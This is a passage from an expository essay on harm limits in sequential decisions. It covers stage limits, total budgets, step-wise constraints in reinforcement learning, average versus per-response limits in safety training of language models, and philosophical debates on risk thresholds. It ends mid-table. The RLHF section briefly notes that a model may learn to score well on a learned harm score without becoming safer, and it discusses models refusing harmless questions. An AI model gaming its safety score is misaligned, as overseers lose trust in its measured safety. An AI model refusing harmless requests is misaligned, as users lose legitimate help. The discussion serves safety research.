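However, about 0.073 of that harm now happens during stage 2, which is more than 0.06. Counting harm against the decision that caused it suits a doctor who has to justify each decision, but not a hospital that can handle only a limited number of emergencies at a time.

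This approach also requires the effects of different decisions to add up. In setting II, strong treatment at stage 2 raises harm only if the patient had strong treatment at stage 1, so there is no obvious way to divide the harm between the two decisions.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that suggests physical activity up to twice a day. The planned trial, ADAPT, will measure each week how its 75 participants feel about being active. A suggestion may improve that week's result, but too many suggestions may make the app seem less useful, which affects the result a week later. Most such systems in use aim at near-term outcomes, although some allow for longer-term effects. The ADAPT software keeps an estimate of how useful each participant finds the app, along with summaries of recent behaviour.

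One version of the software adds $\gamma\Phi_{w+1} - \Phi_w$ to the reward for week $w$, where $\Phi_w$ is the estimated usefulness and $\gamma$ is the weight on the following week relative to the current one. A week of annoying suggestions then lowers the reward immediately. Over an unlimited number of weeks with $\gamma$ below 1, the added terms nearly all cancel:

$$\sum_{w=0}^{\infty} \gamma^w\big(\gamma\Phi_{w+1} - \Phi_w\big) = -\Phi_0$$

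The sum depends only on the starting value, so the best policy does not change. If a total budget used the same weights, the same adjustment to harm would change it only by a constant. But the adjustment would also change the harm counted in each week, which could change which policies meet a weekly limit. Anyone who uses stage limits therefore has to decide when harm counts, as well as how much to allow.

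### How a limit can reward delay

If a limit covers only immediate harm, a policy can comply by replacing immediate harm with delayed harm. Suppose a new treatment has the same benefits as strong treatment and harms 10% of patients, but only 2% before the stage ends. A limit of 0.06 allows strong treatment for only half of the patients, which harms about 60 in 1,000, but it allows the new treatment for everyone, which harms about 100 in 1,000. A method that maximizes benefit under this limit will choose the new treatment, and would still choose it if the delayed harm were three times as common.

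If the delayed harm appears during stage 2, it counts toward the stage 2 limit. The extra 0.08 from stage 1 then brings expected harm at stage 2 to at least 0.10, so no stage 2 rule can meet a limit of 0.06. If the harm appears after the last stage, no limit applies to it.

Some actions do harm only later. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider an app that can survey its users to find out how they are doing. In their model, a survey affects results only through the user's later condition, for example by making the user less engaged. A limit on immediate harm would therefore allow any number of surveys.

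Early cancer trials can miss delayed harm in the same way. Researchers have traditionally chosen doses in these trials by counting severe side effects in the first treatment cycle, according to *Evaluating Early-Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*. A drug whose side effects build up over several cycles could look safe on this measure.

Delaying harm from one stage to a later one does not help a policy stay within a total budget, because the same harm counts the same toward the budget at any stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) recommends cumulative limits for this reason when safety violations appear long after the actions that caused them. But a total budget also does not count harm that appears after the records end, so delaying harm past that point can still help a policy comply.

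## How can an AI system keep to a limit at every step?

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. The usual way to make it safe is to score dangerous actions for harm and limit the expected total score for each run. A run can contain thousands of decisions, so the software has many chances to offset a dangerous step with safe ones.

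For a robot that must never hit an obstacle, a low expected total of harm is not enough. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) therefore limits the harm at every step. The limit applies to each situation the robot can be in, so it is closer to a history-specific limit than to a stage limit. This avoids the problem in the proof by Liu and colleagues, because checking an action's immediate harm doesn't require predicting how often each situation will arise.

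### Counting violations without cancellation

Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two steps have costs of 0.9 and 0.1. The first is 0.4 above the limit and the second is 0.4 below it. A signed sum of these differences is zero, as if nothing had gone wrong. If only the excesses count, the total is 0.4. Over $K$ runs of $H$ steps each, with a limit of $\tau$, the total violation is

$$\text{Viol}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(c_{k,h} - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

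where $c_{k,h}$ is the average cost of the action taken at step $h$ of run $k$, in the situation where the software took it.

Cancellation is a bigger problem during learning, because the software's policy changes from run to run. With a limit of 0.5 per step, software could alternate between runs with an expected harm of 0.9 at every step and runs with 0.1. Its signed total would be zero after every second run even if it never learned to comply, while its total excess would keep growing.

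Counting excesses has drawbacks too. With a limit of 0.5 per step, costs of 0.5 and 0.5 comply, while costs of 0.6 and 0 count as a violation of 0.1, although their total is much lower. This is the efficiency objection to stage limits again. Also, because $c_{k,h}$ is an average, an action that half the time causes a crash with a cost of 1 has a cost of 0.5 and meets the limit.

### Safe actions and dead ends

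A car going too fast toward a bend may not have broken any limit yet, but it may already be too late to keep it on the road. The definition of a safe action therefore has to account for later steps. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) define an action as safe if its average cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to is safe, meaning that the state has at least one safe action. The definition refers to itself, but one can find the safe actions by working backward from the last step, where only the cost limit matters because no steps follow.

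In an invented example, a delivery robot makes three decisions, and the limit is 0.5 at each.

| Step | Place | Action | Average cost | Where it leads | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hall | Wait | 0.1 | End | Yes |
| 3 | Hall | Push through | 0.7 | End | No |
| 3 | Stairs | Wait | 0.8 | End | No |
| 3 | Stairs | Turn back | 0.6 | End | No |
| 2 | Corridor | Go on | 0.2 | Hall | Yes |
| 2 | Ramp | Brake | 0.3 | Stairs | No |
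| 2 | Ramp | Coast | 0.2 | Stairs | No |
| 1 | Start | Main route | 0.1 | Corridor | Yes |
| 1 | Start | Shortcut | 0.1 | Corridor (90%) or ramp (10%) | No |

At step 3, the hall has a safe action but the stairs have none, so a safe plan must avoid the stairs. Both actions on the ramp have an immediate expected harm below 0.5, but both lead to the stairs, so the ramp is unsafe too. The shortcut has no more immediate expected harm than the main route, but it can lead to the ramp. The only safe plan is therefore to take the main route, then go on, then wait.

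The other kinds of limit would allow the shortcut. If the robot takes it and then always chooses the lowest-cost action, its expected cost is 0.1 at step 1, 0.2 at step 2 and 0.15 at step 3. These are well below a limit of 0.5 on the average cost at each stage, and their sum is well below a total budget of 1.5. The backward definition rules the shortcut out because one run in ten ends on the stairs.

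It also rules out the gamble described earlier, because one of the gamble's outcomes is a state with no safe action.

However, the definition depends only on whether an action can lead to a dead end, not on how likely that is. The shortcut would be unsafe even if the chance of reaching the ramp were one in a million. On a real road, almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to a situation with no safe way out, so a strict reading could leave no safe actions at all. Zuo and colleagues assume that at least one safe policy exists from the starting state. In practice, someone has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to include in the model, which requires a judgement about probability that the definition leaves out.

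### Learning which actions are safe

The robot's designer could fill in the table above, but reinforcement learning is mostly for cases where nobody knows each action's cost or where it leads. The algorithm that Zuo and colleagues propose starts by treating every action as safe. After each run, it updates the average cost it has observed for each action and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as observations accumulate. It excludes an action if even this low estimate is above the limit. It then works backward, excluding any action that has led to a state where every action is excluded.

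This approach allows an action until evidence shows that it is dangerous. It is very unlikely to exclude a safe action, so the software can still find the best safe policy. However, the software has to try dangerous actions before it can exclude them.

Zuo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of runs, apart from logarithmic factors and a fixed term. With 100 times as many runs, the main part of this bound is about 10 times as large, so the bound on the average violation per run falls to about a tenth. They prove a similar bound for the reward lost compared with the best safe policy. If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least some fixed amount, the bound on the total violation grows only logarithmically with the number of runs.

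In one of their tests, a simulated agent crossed a five-by-five grid in 10,000 runs of 20 steps. Its expected violation fell from 0.383 per run in the first 500 runs to 0.047 in the last 500. In those last runs it was still breaking the limit, and its average reward was 10.553, slightly above the 10.476 that the best safe policy would earn. Rewards can cancel in the same way as costs. Runs that earned extra by breaking the limit offset runs that earned too little, so the signed total of lost reward was −2,406, which makes the agent look better than the best safe policy. Counting only the shortfalls gives a loss of 1,428.

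Another test shows how much the backward step matters. One branch gave a reward of 1 and the other 0.4, but the higher-reward branch led after three steps to a state where both actions had a cost of 0.8, above the limit of 0.6. Over 10,000 runs, the full algorithm had a total violation of 11.99, or about 60 visits to that state. A version that judged each action only by its own cost had a total of 1,994, or about 9,970 visits. That version had also learned that both final actions exceeded the limit, but it kept taking the branch that led to them. When one of the final actions was safe, the full algorithm still allowed the branch, so it was not avoiding every branch that contained an unsafe action.

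### The harm needed to learn

The harm the software does while learning depends on how clearly the dangerous actions exceed the limit. Zuo and colleagues tested an action that sometimes led to a dead end where every action was 0.2 above the limit. The software took this action 117 times on average before permanently excluding it when the chance of reaching the dead end was 40%, and 932 times when the chance was 5%. In both cases it reached the dead end 46.5 times on average, because it needed the same number of observations there.

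A rarer danger therefore took longer to discover but did the same amount of harm before the software learned to avoid it. With the chance of reaching the dead end held at 20%, reducing the excess cost from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number of visits from 26 to 214. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into furniture, but it clearly would not be if each visit killed someone.

These figures are also lower than they would be with the uncertainty margin used in the proof, because the tests used a margin only 17% as wide. The number of observations needed to exclude an action grows with the square of the margin, so the full margin would require about 35 times as many. The guarantee assumes the full margin, so it does not cover the good results from these tests.

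Xiong and colleagues explain that software that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot avoid violations entirely. To do better, it needs some information in advance. Zuo and colleagues mention a method by Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) that aims for no violations at any point during learning. The method requires a starting set of actions known to be safe, and knowledge of which states each action can lead to. Other methods start from a known safe policy, or a known safe action in each state, and explore from there.

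The known safe policy might be the standard treatment for a patient, or stopping for a robot. But stopping is not always safe, for example in the middle of a motorway, so someone has to establish that the starting policy is safe, perhaps in a simulation or from past experience. These methods can avoid harm during learning because other people have already collected the evidence.

### What to do when no safe action is left

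Software can reach a dead end through bad luck or because it has not finished learning. The algorithms of Xiong and colleagues and of Zuo and colleagues ignore cost when their estimates indicate a dead end, and choose the action with the highest estimated reward, on the reasoning that a violation can no longer be ruled out. But violations can differ in size. On the stairs, the delivery robot can turn back at a cost of 0.6 or wait at a cost of 0.8, and an algorithm that ignores cost might choose to wait.

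Li and colleagues, who aim for no violations at any step, handle this better. Their method estimates the worst violation that will occur from each state onward if the software acts as safely as possible from then on. If $h(s)$ is the violation in state $s$, with positive values meaning that the state is unsafe, and action $a$ leads to state $s'$, then

$$Q(s,a) = \max\{\,h(s),\; V(s')\,\}, \qquad V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a)$$

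$Q(s,a)$ is the worst violation from state $s$ onward if the software takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterward. $V(s)$ is the same quantity when the first action is also the safest available. This is another backward calculation, but it keeps the worst value along the path instead of the sum. Where $V(s)$ is zero or less, the software maximizes reward using only actions that keep it safe. Elsewhere, it tries to minimize the worst future violation. On the stairs, this rule would favour turning back.

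The equations assume that each action has only one possible result, and the software has to learn $Q$ from data. Li and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the trained software is safe. In simulations with drones and a fighter jet, it performed the tasks about as well as or better than the other methods they tested and seldom classified an unsafe state as safe.

### Dividing the remaining budget by the remaining steps

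Another approach starts from a total budget and derives a limit for each step. Tomashevskiy divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. If $R$ is the remaining budget and $n$ steps remain, including the current one, the next action may cost at most

$$\frac{R}{n}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and a factor of 1 or less lowers the limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. A separate program, called a shield, checks each action the driving software proposes and replaces any that would exceed the limit with a safer one.

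With a budget of 1 and ten steps, the first limit is 0.1. If the first nine steps use none of the budget, the limit rises to 0.2 at step 6, 0.5 at step 9 and 1 at step 10, so the last action may use nearly the whole budget. If a step limit is meant to prevent a single very dangerous action, the formula fails exactly when the earlier actions have been safe.

The total still stays within the budget, because no step can spend more than what remains. But the formula does not make the shield stricter as costs accumulate, although Tomashevskiy describes it that way. If a step costs $c$, and $c$ is at most $R/n$, the next limit is

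$$\frac{R-c}{n-1} \;\ge\; \frac{R-R/n}{n-1} \;=\; \frac{R}{n}$$

The limit from the budget therefore stays the same or rises after every step that complies. It falls only if an action uses more of the budget than the shield allowed, for example because the shield's estimate was too low. Otherwise, only the traffic factor can make the shield stricter.

A fixed cap on each step's limit would solve the problem at the last step. With a cap of 0.2, the last action could cause at most 0.2 in expected harm, and the software could still use some of the allowance it had saved. A cap of 0.1 would turn the total budget into an equal limit of 0.1 for every step, and the formula would have no effect unless an action exceeded its limit.

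In Tomashevskiy's four driving simulations, which covered merging, motorway driving, an intersection and a racetrack, the shield reduced the mean collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, with reductions ranging from 84% at the intersection to 96% on the racetrack. The baseline was the same driving software without a shield, so the results show that blocking dangerous actions helps, but not whether the budget formula does. A shield with a fixed limit might have done as well, so the obvious next test would be to compare the two.

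The tables also probably contain some errors. In three of the four simulations, they list the same standard deviation for the unprotected software's collision rate, distance and score for risky closeness. Quantities on such different scales are very unlikely to vary by exactly the same amount.

The shield also works only if there is always a replacement action that meets the current limit, which Tomashevskiy assumes. Because the shield checks only the cost of the next action, it could let the delivery robot take the shortcut and then find no acceptable action on the stairs. The backward definition of safety is designed to prevent this.

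### Average limits in language models

Language models, which generate text in response to a user's prompt, raise the same question in a different form. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, training maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness under a limit:

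$$\max\; E[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response, $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the harm score and $d$ is the limit. The averages are taken over all prompts and responses, so very safe responses to some prompts can offset harmful responses to others.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for very safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in an average. In their example, a response is safe if its harm score is zero or less. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. An extremely safe response to one user does not help another user who receives dangerous advice.

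They also found this problem in practice. One model had an average harm score below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

### A limit for each response

To stop safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, Peng and colleagues replace every negative harm score with zero before taking the average. The average can then be zero only if every score is zero, so a limit of zero requires every response to be safe. This is the same idea as counting only the excesses in robotics. This limit is stricter than one on the average for each prompt, because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, and a safe answer cannot offset an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

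During training, safe responses affect the model only through their helpfulness. Unsafe responses also bring a penalty, whose weight rises, up to a cap, as long as the model keeps producing them. The table compares the results with those of Safe RLHF on two small open models. The first three columns of figures come from the helpfulness and harm scores, and the last comes from GPT-4's judgments on a partly different set of prompts.

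| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average harm score | Safe responses | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Average limit | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Limit for each response | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Average limit | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
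| Llama3.2-3B | Limit for each response | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The difference was clearest for Alpaca, where the two methods had similar average harm scores, but 9.4% of responses were unsafe under the average limit and 3.9% under the limit for each response. The Llama model trained with the average limit had an average harm score well below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe.

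Neither method met the stricter limit, since some responses were still unsafe. GPT-4 also rated far fewer responses as safe than the harm model did. The different prompts may explain part of this gap. But training and the first evaluation both relied on learned harm scores, so a model may also have learned to score well without becoming equally safe. If the scores are inaccurate, limiting the score of each response may not prevent harmful ones.

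The limit for each response did not make the models less helpful. A tighter limit cannot raise the best achievable benefit, but training does not find the best policy, so a method with a tighter limit can still do better in practice. For instance, this method stops rewarding the model for making a response safer once it is safe, which may help training improve helpfulness more.

### Between the average and the individual response

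Some later methods still limit the average but enforce that limit more reliably. Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that guarantees this with high probability. The guarantee accounts for errors in estimating the average, but even a model that is certain to meet an average limit can give some users harmful responses.

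*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model's whole range of harm scores with that of a reference model. The method sorts each model's scores from lowest to highest and compares them at each rank. Ideally, the new model scores lower at every rank, including among the worst responses. In the paper's tests, the method led to less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

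But their constraint only requires the improvements across ranks to add up to a minimum, and it ignores any ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a harm score of 2. If 90% of the new model's responses score 1 and the other 10% score 10, the total improvement is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The new model would pass a minimum of 0.5, although its worst responses are five times as harmful as before. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to the worst responses. With all the weight on the worst 10%, the new model would fail.

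To prevent this kind of trade, one would have to count the ranks where the new model is worse and require that count to be zero. Counting only positive differences works as a safety measure when they are excesses of harm, but when they are improvements, the total leaves out the setbacks.

### Exemptions for difficult prompts

A limit for each prompt may be impossible to meet for a few unusual prompts, or meeting it may make the model much worse overall. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets a limit for every training example but lets the model exceed some limits in return for a penalty. For safety training, the probability of a refusal has to be above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each harmless one. The second requirement matters because a model with a low average refusal rate could still refuse a few harmless questions every time.

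Each training example has its own weight on risk, and an exemption of size $u$ adds a penalty of $\beta u^2$, where $\beta$ sets how heavily exemptions are penalized. As with Lei and Qu's squared penalty, the best size is proportional to the weight, so a prompt with three times the weight of another gets an exemption three times as large. This is efficient, but the largest exemptions go to the prompts where safety conflicts most with performance. Some of these prompts may be mislabelled, in which case an exemption is sensible, but others may be dangerous requests that closely resemble ordinary ones, where an exemption is least welcome. A developer would need to review the exemptions before relying on the method.

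In tests on small language models, Hounie and colleagues found fewer large violations than with limits on the average, while performance stayed largely the same. The limits and penalties apply only to the training examples, so the model can still break the limit on a new prompt.

### A budget within each response

A limit can also apply after training, while a language model generates text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances helpfulness against harm at this stage and leaves the model unchanged. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fixed harm budget for each response. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, so each token is a step. The paper's method, InferenceGuard, tracks the remaining budget as part of the current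 state. It generates several possible continuations, estimates which will stay within the budget, and keeps the most promising ones.

In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability 1. If a response that exceeds the budget has an infinite penalty, even a small chance of such a response makes the expected penalty infinite. So if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, its chance of exceeding the budget must be zero. The argument requires that harm scores are never negative, so that later tokens cannot cancel out harm from earlier ones, and that some policy can always stay within the budget.

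The actual program only approximates this policy, because it uses a large finite penalty, checks a limited number of continuations and relies on a learned estimate of future harm. The ideal policy would almost surely keep every response within the budget. With a budget of 10, the program did so for 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% from Beaver-7B-v3, which had. Ji and colleagues also tested methods that subtract a fixed penalty for harm. Some of these had a reasonable level of average harm, but none kept every response within the budget.

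Generating several continuations helps to avoid dead ends, because a program that commits to each token as it goes cannot recover once the budget has run out. InferenceGuard can discard a bad continuation and try another before the user sees anything, whereas a car or a doctor cannot take back an action in this way.

Each response has its own limit, but the limit applies to the response's total, not to each step within it. A long answer could be harmless until the last sentence and then use all 10 units there, as in the example with ten driving steps. That may not matter to a reader who receives the whole answer at once, since the sentence is equally harmful wherever it appears. It matters more if each step is an action with immediate effects, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Because the limit resets with every response, it also does not limit the total harm from a series of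 responses.

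## Do acceptable risks at each stage add up to an unacceptable total?

A 1% chance of harm is small, but 100 such risks lead to one harmful event on average. Expected harms simply add up, whether or not the risks are connected. The chance of at least one harm grows more slowly, because some people suffer harm more than once. If the chance is $p$ at each of $T$ stages, and the results of one stage don't affect the others, then

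$$P(\text{at least one harm}) = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

Here $(1-p)^T$ is the chance of escaping harm every time. With $p = 0.01$, the totals are:

| Stages | Expected harmful events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

A fixed limit at each stage therefore limits the total only if the number of stages is limited too. In the two-stage example, limits of 0.06 keep the total at or below 0.12. But type 2 diabetes can last for decades, and 20 years contain about 43 stages of 24 weeks. The same limit at each stage would allow about 2.6 harmful events per patient and a 93% chance of at least one if the stages are independent.

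Often they are not, and stage averages don't show how far the harm falls on the same patients. With an average risk of 1% at each of 100 stages, anywhere from 1% to 100% of patients could suffer harm at least once. What always holds is Boole's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one harm is no greater than the sum of the chances:

$$P(\text{at least one harm}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T$$

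### Dividing a total among the stages

Boole's inequality also implies that the chance of any harm stays at or below $\Delta$ if one divides $\Delta$ among the stages and keeps the chance of harm at each stage within its share.

The easiest way to divide a total risk limit is equally. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor the risk from AI systems, divides a permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among three components of risk and $T$ future steps, so each share is $\delta/(3T)$. If $\delta$ is 5% and there are 50 steps, each share is 1 in 3,000. The policy must stay below its share by a margin that covers errors in the estimated probabilities. An estimate that could be wrong by 1 in 1,000 is useless with shares this small, so the method requires far more accurate estimates over a long period than over a short one.

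An equal division can also be wasteful. Suppose a ship's voyage has ten legs, nine in open water and one through a rocky channel, and the total chance of running aground must not exceed 1%. Equal shares allow 0.1% on each leg. The risk in open water is almost zero, but if the channel carries a risk of 0.5%, the captain has to take a long detour. Allowing 0.9% for the channel and 0.1% for the other nine legs together would let the ship use the channel within the same total.

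Engineers call this risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the idea to Ono and Williams (2008) and compares it to dividing a scarce resource. The planner chooses the shares of risk that optimize the whole plan. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) describes a method that chooses the shares while the system is running and lets any one share be as large as the total.

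The shares divide a total budget among the stages, although they look like stage limits. In the two-stage treatment example, the efficient division would make them 0.10 and 0.02, so they don't protect people from a very risky stage unless someone also caps them.

Anyone who recalculates the shares along the way has to subtract the risk already taken, even if it caused no harm. The guarantee in *CENTRY* covers the next $T$ steps. If a user allows a new 5% risk of failure in each period, the chance of at least one failure over 20 independent periods can reach 64%.

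### Why the sum is a cautious bound

Adding the chances of harm counts an occasion twice if two harms happen together. This matters little when the harms are independent and rare. If a hundred stages each have a 0.1% chance of harm, the sum is 10% and the true chance of at least one harm is 9.5%. But suppose a storm overloads the same five power lines together 1% of the time. The sum is then 5%, although the chance of any overload is 1%. To prove by Boole's inequality that the grid meets a 1% limit, an operator would have to reduce the chance for each line to 0.2%, which is five times stricter than necessary.

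*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) gives two reasons why the method can be too cautious: the constraints may be correlated, or the planner may have chosen the shares badly. Better shares solve only the second problem. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), which deals with power grids, points out that the method ignores the chance of several violations at once, even with the best shares. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) finds that the bound can be very conservative even with optimal shares.

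Two plans with the same nominal budget can therefore have very different actual risks. In *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a planner chooses the size of a constant input to a system whose output has to stay below a limit at several future steps. The planner tries three ways of dividing one risk budget:

| Division of the budget | Average input allowed | Average chance of breaking the limit |
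|---|---|---|
| More risk at later steps | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| Equal | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| More risk at earlier steps | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The division that allows the largest input is also about seven times as dangerous as the one that allows the smallest, so part of its apparent efficiency comes from a larger risk that the budget doesn't count. The two-stage treatment example didn't have this problem because its budget limited expected harm, which adds up exactly. A budget for the chance of any harm must use either the cautious sum or a model of how the harms are connected.

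### What counts as one stage?

If the limit per stage stays the same, dividing treatment into shorter stages raises the total harm allowed, and whoever chooses the length of a stage may not notice. The stages in DURABLE lasted 24 weeks, but the trial could have used another length. With a limit of 0.06 per stage, two such stages allow total harm of 0.12. If doctors review treatment every 12 weeks and keep the same limit, the 48 weeks contain four stages and the permitted total doubles to 0.24.

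The obvious remedy is to express the limit as a rate. A limit of 0.06 per 24 weeks is 0.0025 per week, so a 12-week stage gets 0.03, and 48 weeks get 0.12 however they are divided into stages. This works well when harm is spread evenly over time. But an operation that harms 2% of patients on a single day causes eight times the harm allowed for a week, and only a third of the harm allowed for 24 weeks. Someone therefore also has to choose the period over which to average the harm. This choice matters less than the choice of stages did, because it affects how concentrated the harm can be but not the long-run total.

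A limit on the rate of harm can also reward delay. A course of treatment that causes 0.12 of harm in 24 weeks breaks the limit. Stretching it over 48 weeks makes it comply, even if it causes the same total harm and patients wait twice as long for the benefit.

Another possibility is to start a new stage only when new information arrives that could change the decision. Splitting the 24 weeks in half would then add a stage only if the doctor saw results at week 12. This definition fits the argument that separate limits give people time to discover mistakes. New information is a good reason to review a decision, but the number of reviews is a poor basis for deciding how much harm to allow. With a fixed limit per stage, closer monitoring permits more harm. A clinic that checked its patients every four weeks would be allowed six times as much harm as one that checked every 24, although the extra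 checks ought to make treatment safer.

A total budget on top of the stage limits stops anyone from raising the total by adding stages, but adding stages can still weaken the stage limits. With four 12-week stages, a limit of 0.06 at each and a total of 0.12, a policy could cause harm of 0.05, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. That is 0.10 in the first 24 weeks, which the original limit ruled out. Keeping both protections requires a limit for a stated length of time as well as a total for the whole course. Some official rules combine limits this way.

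A total budget also needs an end date. If treatment continues indefinitely, any constant harm per stage eventually adds up to more than the budget. One could allow each stage half of the remaining budget, giving limits of 0.06, 0.03, 0.015 and so on. These never add up to more than 0.12, but by the third stage the limit is below the 0.02 that mild treatment causes. For an activity that has to go on, a limit on the rate of harm is more realistic, though people have to accept that the total will keep growing.

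Even when the total is fixed, very short stages can make the sum of the stage risks overstate the real risk. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) plans a path for a system subject to random disturbances, and divides a total risk equally among a series of checkpoints. Doubling the number of checkpoints halves each share, so the total doesn't change. But a vehicle that leaves its safe zone for ten seconds commits ten violations if the checks are a second apart, and only one if they are ten seconds apart. The overstatement therefore grows as checks become more frequent. With fewer checks, though, the vehicle could leave the zone and return without violating any constraint. It would be better to count each excursion once, as doctors count an episode of hypoglycaemia once however many low readings it includes.

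### Two skiers

Moral philosophers have debated a similar problem about acts that might be seriously wrong. Some moral theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, such as punishing a person one knows to be innocent. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how such a theory should treat an act when nobody is sure whether it is of the forbidden kind. The theory would rule out nearly everything, including all criminal punishment, if it forbade every act with any chance of being wrong, and almost nothing if it forbade only acts that are certain to be wrong. The natural compromise is a threshold, so that an act may be right if its chance of breaking the prohibition is low enough.

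Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) argues that thresholds lead to contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents their example as follows. Two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The marksman believes that one ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save others, but must never kill someone who endangers them unknowingly. Each skier has the same chance $p$ of being innocent, independently of the other.

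Take a threshold of 5% and let $p$ be 4%. Each shot is then acceptable on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2 = 7.84\%$$

which is above the threshold. The marksman may shoot one skier and may shoot the other, yet may not shoot both. One could reply that only single acts matter. But then a marksman skilled enough to hit both skiers with one bullet would be doing wrong, while one who used two bullets would not, and the number of bullets hardly seems important.

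Huemer turns the complaint into the principle that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases where one act changes the effect of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires alone might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off.

The contradiction arises because the same 5% limit applies to a single shot and to the pair. Stage limits avoid this contradiction if the permitted total is the sum of the limits. But then a stage limit can't be the most harm that any course of action is allowed to cause, so its defenders need a reason to limit harm within a single stage, such as that a hospital can handle only so many emergencies in one period.

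Limits on each stage also need a definition of a stage that isn't arbitrary. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach describes a policy that every week runs a small risk of condemning a child to a life of torture for everyone else's happiness. Each week's risk is below the threshold for acceptable risk, but the accumulated risk eventually exceeds it. Lee-Stronach proves that a theory that judges acts only by their own risk, using a fixed threshold, will sometimes give different verdicts on the same acts when they are described singly and as a sequence.

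### A threshold for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person's risk of being wronged. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because each has a 4% chance of being an innocent victim. The chance that at least one skier is innocent doesn't matter, because no single person faces it.

Huemer points out that the contradiction returns when both acts endanger the same person. In *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing a drug that might do harm. If each drug has an independent 4% chance of harming the patient, each is below a 5% threshold, but the chance of at least one harm is about 11.5%. Huemer thinks such cases are rarer than those with different victims, but they are normal in a sequence of medical treatments,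 where the same patient is treated at every stage. The reply therefore applies to such treatments only if the limit covers each patient's total, like the limit of 15 pounds of weight gain over two stages that Zhu and colleagues used.

Huemer's other objection concerns large numbers of victims. Suppose the threshold is 10% per person, and a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person | Expected innocent deaths |
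|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million civilians, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 |

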